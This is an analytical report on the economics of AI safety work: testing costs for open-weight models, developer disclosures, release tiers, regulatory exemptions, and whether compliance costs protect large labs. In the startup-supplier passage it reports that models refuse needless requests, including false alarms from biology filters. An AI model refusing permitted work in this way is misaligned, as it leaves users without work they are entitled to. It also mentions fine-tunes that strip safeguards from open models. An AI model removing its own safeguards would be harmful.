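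OpenAI did not state the cost in the paper's summary of its results, but it can be roughly estimated. A developer that tried ten kinds of modification in four subjects, with five settings for each, would make 200 altered copies. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) puts a full fine-tune of a Llama 3 model at up to 500 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, 200 of them would cost at most $200,000. Running benchmarks on each copy for $4,400, the average on the public leaderboard described earlier, would add $880,000. The total, before salaries, is close to the €1 million assumed above. Trying every plausible attack would cost far more, and Casper and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive.

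Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for open models more capable than the best closed ones, and simplified evaluation for models well below that level. They also recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, architecture or tools change materially, which makes much of the testing a per-release cost.

Delaying the release of weights is another expense. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI could monitor use and change its plans, but it had to run the model for users.

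### What open-weight developers publish

In October 2025 Casper and colleagues checked the reports for ten widely downloaded open-weight model families, one from each of ten organizations. Six organizations mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately modified model, and none mentioned training the model to resist modification or releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues did not count ordinary safety training and tests, and they warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing.

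| Developer | Release | What it published on safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, 2025 | A paragraph on training data, and a full paper on harmful fine-tuning |
| IBM | Granite 3.3, 2025 | A section on training data |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, 2025 | One to three sentences on training data |
| DeepSeek | R1, 2025 | Nothing on the safeguards counted; a policy for later models in December 2026 |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5, 2025 | Nothing on the safeguards counted; GLM-5.3 followed in stages in 2026 |
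| Thinking Machines | Inkling, 2026 | A short model card and an essay on safe release |

Developers with more money do not always publish longer reports. Thinking Machines, the well-funded American startup led by Mira Murati, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. In *Inkling* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison found its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes robust safety testing, staged releases and research on separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company also held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, so that model had a testing cost of its own.

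Chinese laboratories have begun to publish more. DeepSeek's policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts each new model into one of three levels in each field. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains how they work:

| Level | Ability in the field | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
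| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Also a written finding that the risk is well below the company's red lines |

The committee has at least seven members, so this work needs senior staff at every important release. DeepSeek also tests all candidates for open release without the filters it uses on its own service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Removing filters is a milder test than OpenAI's, because the model may still refuse requests that a fine-tuned copy would answer. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise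 to publish its full analyses for L3 models. It has promised to state in each future model card which risks it evaluated and why it released the model.

Nonprofit and public developers contribute research and open training data. The nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI produced *Deep Ignorance*, which tested how models trained on filtered data hold up under attack. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of its national model, so outsiders can inspect the training data. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla reviewed came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for.

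This documentation doesn't measure spending. OpenAI's paper may have cost less than another developer's unpublished test program. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly cautions against inferring lower investment in safety from differences between open and closed models, because their developers disclose different information.

### The dispute over duties for open developers

Opponents of stricter rules argue that legislators wrote the usual safety duties for companies that run their own models. An open-weight developer cannot verify its users' identities, screen their requests or shut the model down. Tse and colleagues concede much of this. Their framework adapts an earlier one whose safeguards for moderately risky models depended on those controls.

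A law that required developers to control their models after release would amount to a ban on open weights, but current laws mostly require other things. California requires published reports, and the EU requires testing and risk reduction from developers of the largest models, open or not. Both also require incident reports, though an open-weight developer can report only the incidents it hears about. The duty costs little if regulators accept that limit. Requiring the developer to look for incidents among millions of downloads could ruin a small company and would still miss most of them.

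In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues more broadly against restriction. He argues that countries without large data centers depend on open weights, and that users who lose access will move to smuggled chips, informal channels and unsupervised providers. He adds that the most dangerous modifications need almost no compute, so compute thresholds miss them. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards from closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. These points count more against restricting access than against testing before release, which Gomes considers a useful safeguard.

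The argument for testing open-weight models more is that nobody can recall them. Suppose a test has a probability *c* of catching a flaw that is present with probability *p* and does harm *h* each month for *t* months. The test's expected benefit is *cpht*. If a company fixes its hosted model after one month, but downloaded copies of an equally flawed open model stay in use for 24 months, the same test is worth 24 times as much for the open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the question of special requirements for some open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, both propose tiers, and CFG would make the conditions stricter as models become more capable.

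The most important term is *h*, which should include only harm that people could not already cause with other models. A startup whose model is weaker than free alternatives adds very little of this harm, so its release justifies only modest testing, even though it is permanent. DeepSeek's L1 reflects this reasoning and spares small developers most of the expense.

However, the comparison with rivals has a weakness. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months. DeepSeek could hold back an L3 model for a few months, wait for a competitor to publish something stronger, and then release it at L1 without having made it any safer. Each release would add little risk, but the total would keep growing, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

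### How an exemption affects openness

Legal exemptions for open-source models, such as the EU's, reward developers for openness and can change how they release their models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) describes this as a game between two companies. A "generalist" owns a model with performance *α*₀ and chooses its openness *ω*, from near 0 for a closed model to 1 for a fully open one. A "specialist" then fine-tunes the model to performance *α*₁, and the two share the revenue, which equals *α*₁.

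The regulator sets a threshold *θ*. A model with *ω* of at least *θ* is exempt, and a more closed one costs the generalist a penalty *p*, which can stand for the cost of compliance. The generalist's total cost is

*α*₀*ω* + *cα*₁(1 − *ω*), plus *p* if *ω* < *θ*.

The first term covers the work of documenting and releasing the model, including managing its safety risks, and it grows with openness. The second is the cost of hosting, where *c* is the cost per unit of performance, and it falls as users host the model themselves. The generalist earns (*δ*(1 − *ω*) + *εω*)*α*₁, where *δ* is its share of sales and *ε* is the value of a reputation for openness.

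If *α*₁ stays the same either way, a generalist that keeps its model closed and pays *p* does exactly as well as one that opens up to *θ* when

*p* = *θ*(*α*₀ + (*δ* − *ε* − *c*)*α*₁).

A developer facing a penalty below the break-even level keeps its model closed and pays. Suppose *δ* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.15, *c* = 0.01 and *θ* = 0.2, and the specialist adds so little that *α*₁ is about equal to *α*₀. The break-even penalty is then 0.27 for a model with performance 1 and 1.34 for a model with performance 5. A flat penalty of 0.5 would push the weaker developer to open its model, while the stronger one would keep its model closed and pay. If the regulator raised *θ* to 0.5, the weaker developer would lose money whether or not it opened its model, and it would withdraw.

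In the full game, where the companies also bargain over *δ*, a well-chosen rule for a weak model can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves a model that the generalist would otherwise have kept closed. For a strong model, the rule can at most move money from the generalist to the specialist. A badly chosen rule leaves both worse off, and the model stays closed.

Qiu and colleagues leave out the harm an open model might do and competition among several generalists, and they reduce openness to a single number, so their result can't settle whether an exemption is good policy. It does show that an exemption gives developers an incentive to release open weights, which can't be undone, by making that the cheaper option. The EU limits this problem by withholding its exemption from models with systemic risk and from open-source products that make money.

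### Thousands of modified versions

Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of other models. Researchers have documented 146 modified versions of Llama 3 alone. Raza and colleagues estimate that making one takes between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, or $2 to $1,000 at the price used above. A $4,400 evaluation would cost more than four times as much as the most expensive version and 2,200 times as much as the cheapest. The makers are often individuals with no safety budget, and many would give up if they had to pay for an evaluation.

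Testing every model centrally is also unrealistic. At $4,400 per model, testing the 146 versions of Llama 3 would cost about $640,000, and testing two million models would cost $8.8 billion. Tests that include further tampering would cost more.

The modified versions need attention. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards by accident. The law mostly does not address the people who make these changes. The EU generally treats them as new developers only if they use enough compute relative to the original model's training. Llama 3 took 7.7 million GPU-hours to train, so even the largest of these fine-tunes used less than a five-thousandth of the threshold.

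The original developer can cover much of the danger with one worst-case test. If experts try hard to make a model help with a biological weapon and fail, an amateur's version probably can't help either. Spread over the 146 documented versions, a $1 million test would cost about $6,800 per version, and less as people make more. It would not show whether a particular version gives bad medical advice or no longer refuses harmful requests, so someone still has to check the widely used versions. Platforms could focus on those if they could trace which models descend from which, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Regulators have not settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for a harmful purpose, and Tse and colleagues also leave that question open.

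## Whether safety costs protect large developers from competition

Safety costs can shield large developers from competition only if four claims hold:

1. Most of the cost is fixed.
2. Small developers have to pay it.
3. They cannot share it with anyone else.
4. It is large enough to change which companies enter the market or survive in it.

The first three are only partly true. Expert testing and monitoring costs recur, size thresholds exempt most startups from the heaviest duties, and free tools replace much of the fixed work. In the earlier invented example, a startup that borrowed what it could still spent 14 to 29 percent of its budget on safety. Whether a burden of that size changes competition depends on how companies set prices, what other costs new entrants face, and how customers choose a supplier.

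### Fixed costs and the number of competitors

A company's fixed costs don't affect its most profitable price. If it sells *q* units at a price *p*, each unit costs *c* to supply, and its fixed costs are *F*, its profit is (*p* − *c*)*q* − *F*. Since *F* is the same at every price, the best price is the same whether *F* is €1 million or €10 million. Fixed costs do affect whether the company is in the market at all. If (*p* − *c*)*q* does not cover *F*, the company eventually leaves or never enters.

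Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gets the corresponding result for access fees. In Tsoy's model, businesses build products with an AI model and compete by choosing how much to produce. A per-token fee for the AI model reduces their output, but a flat fee does not change it.

The same equations give the number of suppliers that a market can support. If *n* identical companies compete, each earns an operating profit, before fixed costs, of

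*K* / (2 + *γ*(*n* − 1))².

*K* measures the size of the market in money, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as customers become more willing to swap one product for another. With *K* at €1 billion and *γ* at 0.8:

| Suppliers | Operating profit for each | Profit per unit, compared with four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €77 million | 22% higher |
| 4 | €52 million | Same |
| 5 | €37 million | 15% lower |

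Suppose each supplier has €40 million of fixed costs besides safety. The market then has room for four. If safety work adds €2 million to each supplier's costs, each earns €2 million less, but the same four stay and charge the same prices. If it adds €12 million, the four can no longer cover their costs, so one leaves and the other three earn 22 percent more on each unit.

The effect therefore comes in jumps, and it depends on how close the weakest supplier already is to breaking even. If other fixed costs were €50 million instead of €40 million, the €2 million would have removed a supplier. Real companies are not identical, and the one that leaves will be the one with the smallest operating profit, usually a small company. In AI the exit may come late, because investors can fund a loss-making company for years.

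### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rival's higher costs even if the rival stays in business. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that it is better to compete against high-cost companies than low-cost ones. Raising a rival's costs pays off immediately, unlike selling at a loss to drive a competitor out. According to *Raising rivals fixed costs*, a dominant company gains in Salop and Scheffman's model if the extra demand it receives is worth more than the rise in its own average costs.

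Regulation can have this effect if it costs the rival more. Suppose two companies each spend 40 cents to supply a unit that no customer values at more than €1, and *γ* is again 0.8. Tsoy's equations give these changes in operating profit:

| Added cost per unit | Large company's profit | Small company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents for both | Down 16% | Down 16% |
| 1 cent for the large company, 5 cents for the small one | Up 6% | Down 24% |

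The large company gains only if its rival's cost per unit rises by more than 2/*γ* times as much as its own, which here is 2.5 times. This threshold is higher when the products are less alike. At a *γ* of 0.2, it is ten times. A laboratory selling the best model may therefore gain little when costs rise for a startup whose model is a year behind, since few customers were choosing between them.

This mechanism works only if the safety cost grows with use. A fixed cost doesn't change the small company's price or output, so the large company gains nothing unless the small one leaves the market or decides not to enter.

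Per-use safety costs may not differ enough between developers to affect competition. A text classifier does the same amount of computing per token whichever model it monitors, so a rule requiring one would add about the same cost per answer for large and small developers, leaving both worse off. A large developer could gain an advantage if it had enough traffic to justify switching to a probe.

### Safety and training compute as barriers to entry

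Training is a much larger fixed cost than safety, and economists and lawyers disagree about whether even training costs keep competitors out. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have warned that AI could be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two, because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap. In response, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that a fixed cost has to be judged against the size of the market. It estimates that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, compared with about $5 billion for answering users' queries and more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also overtook Google, which in 2017 had more money, more computing power and the invention behind modern language models.

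Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can enter the market cheaply. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Ability rises slowly with compute, so a model slightly behind the best can cost far less. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 at a reported cost of just over $5 million, though that figure is incomplete, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

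A safety program costing a few million dollars will hardly close the market at the frontier if billion-dollar training runs have not. The Future Society's estimates support this, putting safety costs for large models at around 1 percent of investment or less. Safety costs matter more for companies that train cheap models.

A simple model of entry makes the comparison more exact. Suppose a startup needs *T* to train and launch a model and *S* to make it safe, and enters if it expects to earn at least *T* + *S*. The safety cost then stops only the startups that expect to earn more than *T* but less than *T* + *S*. If good prospects are rare, so that half as many startups expect to earn €20 million as expect to earn €10 million, the share that safety costs deter is

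*S* / (*T* + *S*),

which is the same as the safety burden. With *S* at $2 million, the cost would deter about 2 percent of startups that need $100 million for the rest of their work, and 29 percent of those that need $5 million.

This creates a problem for the fast followers in Goldstein and Salib's account. If *T* halves every eight months, a $100 million model costs $12.5 million to match two years later. The same $2 million of safety work would rise from 2 to 14 percent of the total. So as the compute barrier falls, the safety barrier becomes relatively higher, unless safety work gets cheaper just as quickly. That may well happen for followers, because by then their models will add little to what people can already download and will take less effort to test. Followers would lose that advantage if a customer or regulator demanded the same tests of every model.

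### Evidence from European privacy law

AI safety laws are too new for researchers to know which companies they drive out. The closest well-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that processes EU residents' personal data, wherever it is based.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

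"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" explains the fall in new apps after the GDPR by a fixed cost of entry. A developer launches an app if the revenue it expects exceeds the cost of development, and the GDPR raised the cost while lowering the revenue. Because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, the law kept out future successes along with failures. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total. AI startups also have to pay for testing before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so this part of the argument applies to them.

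The finding that a third of apps left because of the GDPR is much weaker than it looks. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, point out that Google was removing many apps from its store at the time. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it removed those that nobody had updated. It was also removing apps without proper privacy policies and getting better at detecting copies of other apps. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, held steady in the quarter when the law took effect and shrank only slightly in the next. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and ruled them out because of their timing, but Kollnig and Binns think they missed the Android requirement.

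The reply is a weaker challenge to the finding on new apps, since a purge of old apps does not prevent new launches. Kollnig and Binns suggest that stricter review and a change in how the store ranked apps may explain part of the fall in new apps, but they accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. The best evidence that it did is a survey of 650 German developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business. Even so, it makes a real but smaller effect more plausible than the loss of a third of all apps.

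*Privacy and Market Concentration* tested whether the law favored large suppliers. The researchers recorded which outside technology companies, or vendors, more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, traffic measurement and similar services. In the week after enforcement began, sites used 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors and were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

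In this case small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, largely regardless of whether they could afford to comply. Something similar could happen in AI if a bank or hospital decided that buying from a well-known lab was legally safer. Exempting a startup from safety duties would not help it then, and might make the buyer more nervous.

In studies of company accounts, the GDPR consistently hurt small companies more than large ones. According to *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), companies exposed to the law lost 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit, while large ones were hardly affected. But Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues found a much milder effect on costs in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024). From seven years of a cloud-computing provider's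 records, they estimated that the law made data 22 percent more expensive for European companies, which raised their total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

The two results can be reconciled. A company that spends €95 for every €100 of sales makes €5. If its costs rise by 0.4 percent, or 38 cents, its profit falls by almost 8 percent. A cost that is a tiny share of spending can therefore hurt a company with thin margins. Startups that make losses have no profit to reduce, so for them the relevant measure is how much sooner they run out of money.

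Compliance costs rose with company size, but less than proportionally. Surveys that MIT Sloan cites put the cost at $1.7 million for small and midsize companies and up to $70 million for large ones, about 41 times as much. If a company 1,000 times the size of a small one spent $70 million, its burden relative to its size would be about one twenty-fourth of the small company's.

The GDPR differs from AI safety rules in three ways that limit how well its effects predict theirs. It covers small companies, while most AI laws exempt them from the expensive duties. Its largest fines are €20 million or 4 percent of revenue, whichever is greater, so a tiny company could in theory owe many times its yearly sales. The AI Act mostly prevents this by setting lower caps for small firms. The GDPR also reduced revenue, with 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reporting that they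 earned less, whereas safety testing rarely takes away a developer's main source of income.

The effect of safety costs on competition also depends on how much it costs to enter the market. An app can cost very little to build, so a legal bill of a few thousand euros may double the cost of launching it. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model is in a similar position, but for a company training its own model near the frontier, the same bill would be a small part of the total cost.

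### How the burden varies with size across American companies

The GDPR is a single law, and its effects may be unusual. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the cost of following all government rules. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with government data on staff and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average company spent 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory work, or 3.33 percent under a broad definition that includes taxes.

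The share of payroll that companies spend on compliance rises until they have about 500 employees and then declines. In the published version, by Trebbi and Zhang, the share at companies of that size is about 47 percent higher than at the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The share is therefore about a quarter higher at the largest companies than at the smallest.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small businesses and the decline to fixed costs, since large companies hire specialists and centralize the work. They found no sign that inspectors treated companies of different sizes differently enough to explain the pattern.

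These figures count against the claim that regulation always weighs most on the smallest companies, but they leave out some of what a startup would worry about. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that published a summary of the research, lists omissions including the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, payments to outside lawyers and accountants, and lost opportunities. A startup with no compliance staff pays mainly for the first two. The data also exclude companies that regulation kept from starting.

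State AI laws could produce the same curve. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue pays little or nothing, one just above that threshold pays 0.4 percent of revenue, and Anthropic, at its third-quarter 2026 rate of $17 billion a quarter, pays 0.003 percent. Any protection for the largest laboratories would then be mainly against companies that are already big enough to challenge them. For those companies, 0.4 percent of revenue is a small burden, though independent audits could increase it.

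*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is more skeptical of the whole argument. It lists the claim that compliance costs "allegedly prove fatal" to startups among those that advocates use to justify sacrificing protections for speed. The American evidence gives that skepticism some support, since compliance costs averaging 1 to 3 percent of payroll are rarely fatal. But that average covers restaurants, banks and factories, so the burden could still be heavy in one new industry.

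### Costs that reach startups through their suppliers

In a post for the Cato Institute, Brian Chau, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, argued that policymakers focus on the industry's leaders and overlook the damage to startups. He was criticizing proposals from a Commerce Department agency under President Biden for audits at every stage of the AI supply chain. Chau objected that the audits would burden developers whose products could not cause the harms in question, and that the fixed cost would fall hardest on companies with the least time and capital.

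Size thresholds address much of this complaint, at least in laws that have them. Chau's other complaint is harder to fix with an exemption. Many startups build on another company's model and try out several before choosing one. He describes one that specializes GPT-4 to explain scientific papers, and another that chains several models together to explain a company's software to new programmers. If the supplier trains its model to refuse more requests, startups lose engineering hours working around pointless refusals, even though no law applies to them.

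Some of these refusals come from the supplier's own choices and would exist without any law. Large corporate customers face them too, but can negotiate for different settings. Claude Fable 5's biology filters, for example, produced false alarms. Anthropic later reduced biology blocks, which suggests that suppliers have their own reasons to reduce such refusals.

Disclosure rules can instead help newcomers. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a market in which a business adapts an established developer's AI model and a new developer arrives later. The more the established developer publishes, the more cheaply the business can adapt the newcomer's model too, because the business can reuse some of the published tools and settings. Besides adding paperwork, a duty to disclose therefore causes the established developer to lose customers.

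But the established developer can respond by changing its prices. Without the rule, it might charge a low fee at first so that the business gains experience with its model and stays. If mandatory full openness means it can't keep the customer, it has no reason to hold the fee down. The business then pays more and may adapt the model less, and Xu and colleagues show that the total effect can be a loss. They analyze complete openness as an extreme case. The reports that California and the EU require disclose far less that a rival could use, so both effects would be smaller.

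### Voluntary safety work and undercutting

The argument so far assumes that developers are required to do safety work. But companies chose to do much of the most expensive safety work of 2026, such as OpenAI's two-week training pause and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. Journalists, legislators and outside graders watch the famous labs closely and mostly ignore startups. Where safety work is voluntary, large developers may therefore pay for it while small ones don't.

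In the earlier example with two companies, suppose the large one spends an extra 2 cents per unit on safety and the small one spends nothing. The large company's operating profit falls by 11 percent and the small company's rises by 4 percent. If a law then makes both spend the 2 cents, each company's profit ends up 7 percent below its original level. The law adds nothing to the large company's safety spending, and the company regains more than a third of the profit it had lost.

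A laboratory that already does safety work has a financial reason to support a law that requires the same of its rivals. It may want to shut out competitors, or it may want to stop losing business for being careful. Its support alone does not show which motive it has. The law's scope is better evidence, because a company trying to shut out startups would not want them exempt.

Skipping safety work lets a developer undercut competitors on price only if that work adds to per-use costs, since fixed costs do not affect the price a company should charge. Skipping fixed or per-release work saves time instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If a model leads the market for six months, a three-week delay takes away about 12 percent of that time. The report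 also found limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

Small developers benefit from large ones' safety spending in another way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety research as having high upfront costs and benefits that spread to others, so competing companies will tend to do too little of it. A startup that uses Petri or a free classifier receives some of those benefits. The same paper found little sign that the major developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A startup can be judgment-proof. If it has €5 million and its model does €500 million of damage, it can lose at most 1 percent of what it owes, so it has less reason than a rich laboratory to spend money on prevention.

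But large developers do not reliably do more safety work, as xAI's failing grade showed. The undercutting argument applies best to a few careful laboratories, and some of their less careful rivals are just as large.

### Buyers who pay for safety and developers who can afford it

Undercutting also fails if customers prefer the safer product. Tsoy's main model describes how that preference could affect the price a developer can charge. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider and the agencies can each pay for more safety training, and they bargain over the price of access. A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it.

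The agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The provider may invest too little. Suppose safety training costs it €6 million and saves the agencies €10 million. If bargaining splits the saving evenly, the provider gets €5 million back and loses €1 million, so it skips the training, even though the training would have left the provider and agencies €4 million better off in total. In Tsoy's model, a legal safety minimum raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and can drive the provider out of the market.

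Tsoy's model uses no market data and covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice, not catastrophes. Customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a pandemic that would mostly harm other people. They may therefore reward the safety work that affects their own business and ignore much of the expensive testing for weapons and hacking risks.

Where buyers pay for safety, economies of scale favor large developers even without regulation, because a provider's safety training serves all its customers at once. Large developers could then offer a safer product than a startup at a lower price.

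Wealth may also explain part of the difference in spending. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, models a developer that cares about safety but is in a race. If each further gain in ability is worth less to the developer than the last, the model predicts that it will spend more on safety as it grows stronger. A laboratory with a two-year lead can spend a month on testing, while the same delay would end a struggling startup's chance of competing. Large safety budgets would then result from a strong market position, even if they also helped to protect it.

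Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice than in theory, because advances spread between companies and no lead lasts long. The reasoning also assumes that the developer shares its critics' concerns. A company that spends on safety because regulators, staff or the public demand it will tend to fund whatever satisfies them, so a larger budget may produce more visible work without making the models much safer.
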